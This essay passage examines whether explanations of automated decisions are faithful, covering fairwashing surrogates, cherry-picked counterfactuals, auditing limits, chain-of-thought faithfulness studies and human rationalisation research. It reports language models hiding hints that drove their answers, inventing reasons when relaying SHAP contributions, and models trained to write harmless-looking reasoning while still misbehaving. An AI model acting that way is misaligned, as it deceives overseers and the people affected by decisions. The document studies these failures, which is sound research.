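Suppose a model decides on 50 women and 50 men, and refuses 25 of the women and 15 of the men. The refusal rates are 50% and 30%, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that refuses 20 women and 20 men shows no gap. The most faithful such surrogate accepts five women whom the model refused and refuses five men whom the model accepted. It agrees with the model about the other 90 people, so its fidelity is 90%.

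A gap is even easier to hide when one group is small. With 10 women and 90 men, the same refusal rates mean that the model refuses 5 women and 27 men. A surrogate that accepts two more women refuses 30% of each group and agrees with the model in 98 of 100 cases. In general, the share of cases in which the surrogate must disagree with the model to hide the gap equals the gap multiplied by the smaller group's share of the population.

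These are the best results a company could hope for, because a real surrogate must also be simple enough to read, which reduces its fidelity somewhat. Aïvodji and colleagues tested such surrogates on two datasets. One covered 32,561 people from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. The other covered 6,167 offenders in Florida, and the model predicted who would reoffend within two years. The opaque models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and the surrogates were short lists of if-then rules. Among the surrogates that showed no more than half the model's gap, the researchers picked the one with the highest fidelity.

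| | Census data (women and men) | Florida data (Black and white defendants) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the model's predictions | 13 points | 17 points |
| Gap in the surrogate's predictions | 5.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Fidelity | 90.8% | 74.8% |

The census result is more worrying than the Florida one, because the Florida surrogate disagreed with the model about a quarter of the people and an attentive auditor might reject it for that alone. The researchers also ran an auditing program that ranks inputs by influence. It ranked sex second for the census model and last for its surrogate.

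Individual complaints were even easier to satisfy, because an explanation for one woman only has to reproduce her own result and look fair among people similar to her. The researchers took 2,634 women in the census data who had each received an unfavourable prediction and for whom the gap among similar people was more than 5 points. For each woman, they found a rule list that agreed with her result and showed no gap. In the 100-person example, which used a single surrogate, five refused women could see from the rules that they should have been accepted. If each woman gets her own rules, none of them will see such a contradiction.

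### New people and new models

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested whether a surrogate tailored to one group of complainants would fit other people badly, as an auditor might hope. They drew on the census and Florida data, along with records of 41,175 customers of a Portuguese bank and 29,986 Taiwanese credit-card holders. They used four kinds of opaque model and four measures of unfairness, some of which compare the groups' error rates.

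Surrogates with less than half the model's unfairness kept a fidelity above 92% on the census data, 81% on the Florida data, 96% on the bank data and 90% on the credit-card data. The credit-card figure means little because those models had gaps of 4 points or less. The Florida models had gaps of 24 to 28 points, and surrogates that hid more than half of that imitated them noticeably less accurately. But surrogates built without regard to fairness had only slightly higher fidelity, so an auditor could not have identified the manipulated ones by their fidelity.

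The results were similar for people whose data the researchers had not used to build the surrogates. Many surrogates also worked for other models. In one case, a surrogate built for a neural network matched its predictions 95% of the time and those of three other models trained on the same data 93% to 95% of the time. A company could therefore replace its model and keep using the old explanation.

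Because fidelity is a weak test, Aïvodji and colleagues suggest computing the range of unfairness among all surrogates of a given fidelity. If the low end of that range is close to zero, a surrogate that looks fair is poor evidence that the model is fair. The range was wider for the census data than for the Florida data, which agrees with the other experiments. The range measures how easily a company could mislead people, but not whether one has.

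### Choosing among true statements

A company can make an unfair model look fair without building a misleading surrogate, by choosing among explanations that are each technically correct. The lender in the previous section could truthfully give either income or a past default as the main reason for a refusal, depending on which population it compared the applicant with. The same choice can hide discrimination. If the lender compares a refused woman only with other women, her sex gets a SHAP contribution of zero, however heavily the model relies on it, because everyone in the comparison shares it.

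Counterfactual explanations leave even more room to choose. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, compared the explanations that several programs gave to one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One program changed only the applicant's other investments, and another changed only whether the applicant had a bank account. A third changed all fourteen facts, including sex. By switching programs, the lender could have included any fact it liked in the explanation. Changing a program's settings or running it again can also change the explanation.

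Goethals and colleagues list several motives for choosing explanations selectively besides hiding discrimination. A manufacturer might prefer explanations that attribute an accident to the driver, and a recruiter might favour those that help sell training courses. Even with a fair model, an employer could discriminate through the explanations by giving younger applicants advice they can act on and telling older ones to change things they can't.

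The organisation can also choose the model. Several equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. The models may differ only in arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used in training, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that their predictions are then equally justified. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes that models of nearly identical accuracy can also make the same decision but give conflicting explanations of it.

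Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, showed that an automated search through such models can find one whose explanation supports a conclusion chosen in advance. They compare this to *p-hacking*, in which a researcher tries many statistical analyses and reports the one that gives the desired result. For inputs that were open to this manipulation, a guided search found suitable models about three times as fast as random sampling. A dataset's vulnerability depended on how much the information in its inputs overlapped, which makes sense because a model that can get the same information from either of two inputs can do without one of them.

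Searching among equally accurate models can make decisions fairer, as when a bank looks for the model with the smallest gap between men and women and then uses it. If the bank looks only for a model whose explanations leave out sex, it may end up with one that discriminates just as much by using part-time work as a proxy for sex. Those explanations could be faithful to the model and still give a false impression of how it treats women.

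### When giver and receiver want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that whether explanations are useful depends on whose interests they serve. Engineers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation, and having many to choose from helps them. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context. A bank that has refused a loan is in an adversarial context, because the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the decision.

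An explanation helps a refused applicant to contest the decision, or to do better next time, only if it is true. The bank has an incentive to give her one that she cannot contest. Among people who deal with each other for years, someone who gives false reasons eventually loses credibility, but a refused applicant may never deal with the bank again. She also cannot check the bank's explanation against the model's real reason because, according to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for a decision, only many defensible ways of summarising what it did. On a German credit dataset with twenty facts about each person, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual.

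The claim about true reasons applies only to broad questions such as "Why did the model refuse her?" That question has no definite answer, so the bank can choose a narrower one to answer instead. The bank can still get a definite answer to whether the model would have accepted her if she were a man and everything else in her file were the same, by changing one entry.

A bank also shares some interests with its customers. It loses money when it turns away people who would have repaid, so it has a reason to find its model's errors. But it can show its own staff the explanations that reveal those errors and send customers the ones that suit the bank.

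Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner who can run the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly. In the 100-person example, counting refusals is enough to reveal the 20-point gap. The gap does not establish unlawful discrimination, since the groups may differ in ways that matter to the decision, but the examiner can use it to decide what to investigate. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) take a compatible view in the context of European Union non-discrimination law. They consider post-hoc explanations useful in many cases but reject them as the only guarantee of fairness in high-stakes decisions.

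### What an auditor can detect

People who have been refused can pool their letters, and if they also find enough accepted applicants, they can compare refusal rates between groups. Checking the explanations is much harder. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study an auditor who sees the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people but can't run the model on cases she chooses. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that is supposed to hold for people similar to the applicant. To check the rule, the auditor needs other people similar enough for it to cover, so she can see whether it matches the model's decisions for them.

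The number of people she needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the region. A rule that applies to one applicant in 1,000 therefore takes thousands of cases to check, which a large audit could manage, but regions can be far smaller. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with d facts about each person in which a straight-line rule either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or has a region containing at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With the housing office's forty facts, that limit would be about one person in four quintillion.

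Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg built this example to make the difficulty plain, and real applicants may be easier to group. They accept that some explanations can be audited when the data has few inputs, though their framework does not cover SHAP. For complicated data, they conclude that applicants and campaign groups can never guarantee that explanations are true, and that the only way forward is to give an auditor more access to the model. An auditor who can enter invented files, for instance, no longer has to wait for similar people to apply.

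A surrogate for the whole model is easier to examine. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, first proved that some understatement is unavoidable. Unless the surrogate is perfect, it will show a smaller gap than the model does even if it makes the same kinds of mistakes about both groups. Let T be the share of the model's refusals that the surrogate repeats, and F the share of the model's acceptances that it turns into refusals. If these are the same for women and men,

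gap shown by the surrogate = gap in the model × (T − F)

With T at 90% and F at 10%, a 20-point gap in the model appears as a 16-point gap in the surrogate, so a surrogate that looks fairer than the model doesn't prove dishonesty. Deliberate fairwashing produces a different pattern of mistakes, which an auditor can see by checking each group separately. Both surrogates in this table agree with the model in 90% of cases.

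| | Honest, women | Honest, men | Fairwashed, women | Fairwashed, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's refusals repeated | 90% | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| Model's acceptances turned into refusals | 10% | 10% | 0% | 14% |
| Refusal rate shown | 50% | 34% | 40% | 40% |

Shamsabadi and colleagues' test measures how much the pattern of mistakes differs between the groups and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a set threshold. The auditor needs the complainants' data, including each person's group, and the company's decisions about them. She must also be able to run the surrogate, but she does not need the opaque model. On the Florida data, halving the gap shown by one type of surrogate roughly quadrupled the measured difference.

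The researchers then considered a company that knows about the test and tries to stay below the threshold. With a lenient threshold of 0.2, it could still hide all of a 21.4-point gap. At 0.1, the fairest surrogate that escaped detection showed a gap of 10.7 points, so the company could still hide half the gap. The researchers nevertheless consider the test robust. With a stricter threshold, the company could hide less, but the test would risk accusing companies whose surrogates had merely made uneven mistakes.

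Choosing selectively among correct explanations is harder to detect than manipulating a surrogate, even for an auditor who sees everything the company discloses. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) call an explanation cherry-picked if another ranks higher by the provider's own criterion. In their example, a provider says he prefers explanations that change as few facts as possible. He then tells a woman who was refused that she needed more income and two more years of work, although changing her sex alone would have reversed the decision.

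They tried a similar case on the census data. The provider avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status, and the auditor had the model, the code and the stated criterion. When the provider claimed to choose the nearest counterfactual, rerunning the procedure exposed the discrepancy. When it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, the first ten cases looked normal, but eight of the first 100 showed that it had not followed that criterion.

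Measures of explanation quality did not help detect cherry-picking, because randomness in the program often affected them more than the cherry-picking did. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the explanations that avoided sensitive facts changed fewer facts on average than the unrestricted ones. Rerunning a procedure can confirm that it produces the reported explanation, but the auditor won't know how many other procedures the provider tried first. Hinns and colleagues therefore place more emphasis on setting the procedure in advance.

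Earlier work showed that a biased model can be built so that LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking explanations of it. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicates that attack and reports a quality score that consistently rated the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. The test covered one known kind of manipulation, and the researchers already knew which explanations were correct.

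### Laboratory results and real use

These experiments used public datasets and models that the researchers trained themselves. They show that fairwashing is possible and sometimes easy, but not how often it happens or how often it would fool a working auditor. Goethals and colleagues describe their cases of misuse as scenarios, and none of the studies discussed here documents an organisation that fairwashed a model it was using. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no organisation does this, because few outsiders have enough access to find out.

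People may well choose misleading explanations without intending to deceive more often than they do so deliberately, given how arbitrarily the data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study chose between conflicting explanations. An analyst who runs three explanation programs and sends a customer the result that seems most sensible will probably pass over one that mentions the customer's sex, and may sincerely believe that the program made a mistake.

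## Do a language model's stated reasons produce its answer?

Having a language model write the explanation adds a step at which the reasons can change. How much readers can learn from its text depends on whether the model also made the decision.

In the housing office, the language model only turns the application, the outcome and perhaps a list of SHAP contributions into a letter. It does not produce the score, so anything it adds about why the score was high is a guess. At best, the letter reports the list accurately, which the city can check by comparing the two.

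The city could instead drop the scoring model and ask the language model whether to refuse the claim. Many language models write out some reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A language model produces text one short piece at a time and computes each piece from everything before it, including what it has already written, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But the application also comes before the answer, so the model may get its answer directly from the application and write reasoning that has no effect. The text can look the same in both cases, and there is no list to compare it with. If the city asks for reasons only after the model has answered, those reasons cannot have produced the answer.

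### Putting another model's reasons into words

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how accurately language models relay such a list. They trained scoring models on data about German borrowers, Saudi employees, Portuguese pupils and American law students, and picked 100 people from each dataset who had received unfavourable predictions. Five language models then each wrote an explanation based on the person's file, the outcome and the three largest SHAP contributions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the direction of an input's influence correctly 98.6% of the time and GPT-4.1 94.4%, but GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, did so only 71.2% of the time.

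In 86% of the direction errors, the language model presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. For instance, having one to five years of work experience counted in favour of every Saudi employee who had it, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, presumably because more experience usually sounds better. More women than men had experience in that range, so GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important input right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

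For a third of the pupils, the three largest contributions all pointed towards passing, so the list contained no reason for the unfavourable decision. Two of the language models rationalised the decision by making one up. They wrote that pupils who had never failed a class had a record of past difficulties. GPT-4o mini also rationalised decisions about some employees by changing facts, writing that they had few outside job offers when they had several or at least one.

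Better language models avoid most of this. None of the 19 differences in accuracy between social groups occurred with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. But the task was easy, with three inputs and a tidy table, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned different things to different groups. It told 38% of non-white law applicants that race and gender had played no part, compared with 12% of white applicants. These assurances took up part of the 250-word limit, leaving less room to explain the decision.

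Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, examined a single credit case in detail. The applicant wanted to borrow the equivalent of a year's income, and the loan amount contributed by far the most to the predicted risk. The language model's explanation omitted the loan amount and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture, all of which had lowered the risk. One case can't establish a failure rate, and the language model was very small. However, the researchers had followed the usual advice by giving the language model only the main factors and telling it to translate them without adding anything.

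They propose checking automatically that every factor in the text was on the list, that its direction is right, and that the largest factor appears. Their case failed all three checks. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) goes further and describes a system that returns each mismatch to the language model for correction. Such checks take little effort because the list already exists.

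A list of reasons can mislead even when it is worded accurately. In Pratama and Tseng's data, the lender's internal grade already reflected past defaults, so the separate record of defaults ranked sixteenth of seventeen inputs. A letter that left out past defaults would be faithful to the model, but the applicant wouldn't learn that her defaults had counted against her through the grade.

A language model's reasons for its own prediction can also be attached to another model's decision. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a random forest predicts whether a patient has diabetes. A language model with access to medical references makes its own prediction and gives reasons for it. The system shows the doctor those reasons only when the two predictions match, which they did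 for 82% of test patients. This screens out some errors, but the two models may have relied on different facts, and a doctor could easily mistake the language model's reasons for the random forest's.

Organisations understandably want explanations in prose. In *NEURON* (2026), a paper on clinical explanations, narratives scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, while raw SHAP output scored 0.558. The improvement is mostly in plausibility.

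### Early tests of models' own reasoning

When the language model makes the decision itself, researchers have to test its reasoning by experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments, which used older models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and co-authors arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct answer in every example was in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers without mentioning the position.

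Lanham and co-authors edited models' written reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). If deleting a step or inserting a mistake in it leaves the answer unchanged, the step probably had little effect on the answer. They found signs that larger models depended less on what they had written. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and co-authors put a hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C". Models usually adopted the hinted answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

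Lindsey and co-authors examined what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. They found that it combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table, which gave the rough result of adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. That method does give 95, so the description soundly justifies the answer, but it is wrong about how the model computed it.

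### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether models settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. They put four kinds of yes/no question to five small models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". At the colon, they recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers that make up its internal state.

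For each task they took 500 questions and compared the activations that preceded a final "yes" with those that preceded a final "no":

w = average activations before "yes" − average activations before "no"

They then scored 500 new questions by how closely the model's activations pointed in the direction w, and calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a question the model goes on to answer "yes" scores higher than one it goes on to answer "no". Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

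They also took correct answers and either replaced the reasoning with three dots or rewrote it to support the opposite answer. The table averages the results over the five models.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by removing reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
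| Judging behaviour | 86% | 86% | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
| Judging claims about sport | 72% | 82% | 0.91 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.75 | 6% | 32% |

The final answer could be read almost perfectly in advance on the two tasks where reasoning hardly affected accuracy, but much less well on logical deduction, where reasoning helped. The 6% in that row probably understates how much it helped, because the prompts still included worked examples with reasoning. The anachronism results show that written reasoning can change an answer that already exists. Those models did not need the reasoning to answer, but they usually followed misleading reasoning when the researchers supplied it.

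Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction w influenced the answer by adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model wrote, a technique called *steering*. For every model and task, this changed the answer more often than adding equally large vectors in unrelated directions did. Large vectors in unrelated directions still changed up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if the model had started guessing.

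The reasoning often changed along with the answer. In one example, a model correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible. Steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. Another language model classified 200 texts that ended in a wrong answer after steering. In 47, a false statement led logically to the answer. In 40, the statements were true but did not support the answer, and 108 had both faults. It classified the other five as sound, which must be a mistake because their answers were wrong. The 47 are the most troubling for someone reading a letter, because the argument is valid and the reader could find the error only by checking the facts.

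Steering continued while the models wrote their final answers, so some of its effect may have been directly on the answer rather than through an earlier commitment. The method also worked poorly on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Its answers were harder to predict in advance on every task except anachronisms, and steering towards the opposite answer changed few of them.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer from the activations, and had another language model try to identify it from the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, they could predict the answer from the activations almost from the start, while the text still read as if the question were undecided. On GPQA-Diamond,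 a set of graduate-level science questions, the activations and the text were much closer in how early they revealed the answer.

The mismatch was the difference between how fast the two kinds of prediction improved, with 0 meaning that they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS 120B it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind its internal state even on hard questions. Passages where a model backtracked or announced a sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the activations also showed a large change of answer, so these passages probably reflected real changes in the model's internal state.

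Research has found that a model's reasoning contributes more to its answer when the model cannot answer without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that reached the same conclusion. If this holds for benefit claims, the reasoning probably contributes to the answer when a claim depends on adding up six months of irregular income, but it may contribute nothing when three addresses in two years are enough to suggest a refusal immediately.

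### Reasons written for a known answer

Sometimes the model receives the answer along with the question, as the city's letter-writing model does. Lindsey and co-authors gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to get an intermediate value of 0.8, then presented its steps as an ordinary derivation.

Developers sometimes do this on purpose. They have many questions with good answers but no reasoning to train a model on, so they have a language model write reasoning that connects the two. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly the known answer steers the writing. At each piece of text, they compared the model's uncertainty about what comes next with and without the answer in view:

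uncertainty given the question and the text so far − uncertainty given the question, the answer and the text so far

A large average difference means that the answer guides the writing throughout, even if it never appears in the text.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the number of words that the reasoning shared with the answer, but it increased the average difference. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer in order to avoid it, much as people who try not to think of something keep it in mind. It worked better to have the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then fill it in. Models trained on reasoning from a refined version of this method scored up to 10 points higher than models trained on reasoning that hid the answer.

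Similarly, if the city shows a language model the refusal and tells it to keep an open mind, the letter may sound more balanced but still depend on the refusal just as much.

A label can influence a language model that has not yet decided. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had language models judge which of two summaries was better, one from a language model and the other from older software. The researchers kept the summaries the same and changed only the source labels, which were absent, correct, swapped or replaced by impressive but meaningless badges. False labels and badges affected both the verdicts and the explanations. Confident or wordy phrasing could also sway the judging models.

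Changing the order of the judge's work reduced these effects considerably. The judge first wrote notes on each summary, with supporting passages, and could not edit the notes afterwards. It then scored the summaries from the notes alone, and finally ranked them. Ben follows a similar order in the housing office when he works out the entitlement before looking at the model's answer.

Language models also write reasons for people's decisions. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that predicting a person's choice correctly or giving a convincing account of it does not show that the model has found out why the person made it. One suggested test is to withhold or swap the outcome. If the city marked a refused file "approved" and the language model wrote an equally convincing approval letter, its letters would not be evidence that the city's decisions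 were right.

### What hint tests can miss

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that planted-hint experiments mislabel incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Reasoning that omits a hint may still describe part of how the model reached its answer.

The researchers first repeated the usual experiment with hints on three small models. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning omitted it at least 80% of the time. They then replaced that reasoning with three dots. This changed more than a fifth of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it did not mention the hint.

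In another experiment, they removed the hint from the question but kept the reasoning that the model had written after seeing it. They measured

P(hinted answer | original question, reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | original question, reasoning written without it)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. When the hint was a suggestion from a Stanford professor, the difference was reliably above zero for all three models. The reasoning had passed on the hint's influence without naming it, so it was not merely a story added afterwards.

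Finally, they sampled repeatedly. With 16 attempts, one model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in the prompt's formatting. The automated judge missed about two-thirds of the mentions of hints, but the results from the first experiment held when the researchers kept only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

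Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint does not make the rest of the reasoning false. But reasoning that omits the deciding factor is of little use to a refused applicant, even if everything else in it affected the answer. She also receives only one letter, not sixteen. To find out whether the missing payslip mattered, the city could add one to her file and run the language model several more times, since its answers may vary.

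The results of hint tests also vary widely with the type of hint and the scoring method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), models acknowledged hints 69.7% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 35.5% to 79.4% across types of hint. For hints that invited the model to agree with somebody, the rate was 53.9% when a language model did the scoring and 97.3% when a program searched for certain phrases. Comparing the average with the 25% and 39% from 2025 therefore doesn't show that models became more honest. None of these figures covers the leading models of late 2026.

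A higher rate of acknowledging hints does not necessarily mean more faithful reasoning. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out that a model adjusted to raise this rate might claim to have used hints it ignored, or might start relying on misleading ones.

### How often researchers rely on the text

Barez and colleagues estimated how often researchers treat a chain of thought as a true account of how a model works. They collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose summaries mentioned chain of thought, and had GPT-4o classify excerpts. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or safety argument depended on the reasoning being faithful. Another 15.2% presented the reasoning to readers as an explanation but did not build on it. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and in work on autonomous systems (14 of 37). The figures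 cover only research papers and don't measure how often hospitals or companies rely on a model's stated reasoning. The section on medicine describes an experiment with radiologists who were shown this kind of text.

Barez and colleagues still want people to read a model's reasoning. It can reveal a harmful plan even if it leaves out much else, and a model may have to write down a complicated plan. But training can undermine this use. In work by Baker and co-authors, models rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning learned to produce it while continuing to misbehave.

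Zerilli's objection that we ask less of people applies here too. Wang notes that when an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice for another, the person can argue convincingly for the one they never made. Barez and colleagues reply that in important matters we can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas many systems present a model's reasoning without that check. They add that researchers may examine a model's internal state in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. Their reply is less convincing for the housing office, where the official who could check the language model's reasons may look only for evidence that supports them.

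## Do people who must justify a model's answer test it or defend it?

Unlike the explanation program and the language model, the official in the housing office can open the file, telephone the applicant and overrule the score. He can also write a convincing letter without doing any of these. Even if he is honest, the letter will be faithful only if he knows what led him to refuse, and psychologists have doubted for decades that people know this about their own choices.

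### Explaining one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

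An older experiment by Norman Maier is closer to the housing case, because Maier gave some people a wrong reason along with the right one. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both, and people had to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third said the hint had helped. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the other hint had helped at all.

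Nisbett and Wilson argue that people infer the causes of their behaviour from general ideas about what causes what. In one of their experiments, 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Including a passage about the baby's messy crib made no measurable difference to how moving they found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the effect. Students who read the scene without the passage predicted much the same, so an outsider could have guessed what the first group reported. On this account, people are right about their reasons only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

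By the same account, an official who believes he decides based on the documents would give the missing payslip as his reason. He would be sincere, even if he would have overlooked the missing payslip had the score been 0.30.

These experiments do not show how often people get their reasons wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. Their own guesses about what would influence people, however, were no better than the participants' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested knowledge of what caused a decision, whereas introspection concerns the process of deciding. A shopper might know that she compared the fabrics and settled on the fourth pair without knowing why the fourth seemed better. This is a fair defence of introspection, but the benefit applicant is asking what caused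 the decision.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants spotted only 13% of the switches at the time, and at most 26% including those they later said they had noticed.

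The reasons people gave for switched choices were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real ones. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman might say he liked her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile that the face in front of them did not have. The researchers called this failure to notice the switch *choice blindness*. Hall and colleagues (2010) also found it with jam and tea. Tasters detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was switched for bitter grapefruit.

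This looks like pure rationalisation, since the same person could give reasons for either face, but people who don't mention a switch may still have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which later showed each of them the wrong picture eight times and asked them to explain the choice. They objected to 56% of the switches. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants picked out 84% of the switched pairs from a sheet of all the pairs, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened at switches they did not mention. Up to 33 of the 41 had noticed at least one switch without reporting it.

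Ten people never objected. Nine of them said they had taken the wrong pictures to be part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. These answers suggest that much of the apparent failure to notice the switches was reluctance to complain. Some participants in the 2005 experiment may still have been fooled, because participants in this study looked at each picture for five seconds before they spoke and had more switches to notice.

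In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) changed how willing people were to complain by interrupting a choice experiment with a fake computer error, which an actor playing the experimenter fixed either confidently or helplessly. At the next switch, 44% of people who had met the helpless experimenter reported it, compared with 11% who had met the confident one and 13% who had no interruption. The difference had faded by the last switch. In two further experiments, with 41 and 442 people, the effect was also significant only at the first switch.

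A benefits official who assumes that experts have tested the model is in much the same position as a participant who trusts the experimenter. If the score seems odd, he may suppose he has missed something. The applicant gets the same letter whether he failed to see the error or saw it and kept quiet, but the difference matters to the city because reluctance to speak up is probably easier to change than failure to notice. According to Marchant and colleagues, the inventors of the card trick had no doubt that most people would have caught the switches if that had been their task.

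### Having to answer for a decision

Participants in these experiments had little to lose by giving a bad reason, whereas an official may have to defend his letter to a manager or a tribunal. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify yourself *accountability*. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed a large literature on when it reduces errors of judgement, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. In an interview with the journalist Beck (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not help. The useful kind is "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience", which means knowing before you decide that you will have to justify yourself to somebody whose opinion you can't guess.

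*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports one of the experiments behind this view. The researchers asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected to remain anonymous, while others expected to explain their opinions to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Half wrote down their thoughts on each issue before stating a position, and half afterwards. The researchers then scored these thoughts for complexity. People who saw only one side of the death penalty got the lowest score, and those who weighed several considerations against each other got a high one.

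The results supported three predictions. People who knew their audience's views moved closer to those views. People who did not know them, and had not yet taken a position, thought in more complex ways and anticipated objections. People who had already taken a position put most of their effort into justifying it.

Everyone who expected to explain themselves knew this before they took a position, but those who committed themselves first still defended their position. Advance notice was therefore not enough to make them think critically. Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises another Tetlock study, a mock murder trial in which telling people they would have to justify their verdict improved their judgement only if they were told before they saw the evidence.

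Working professionals may be more inclined than students to please a known audience. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which accountability sometimes led advertising staff to favour information their colleagues would accept over the most accurate information.

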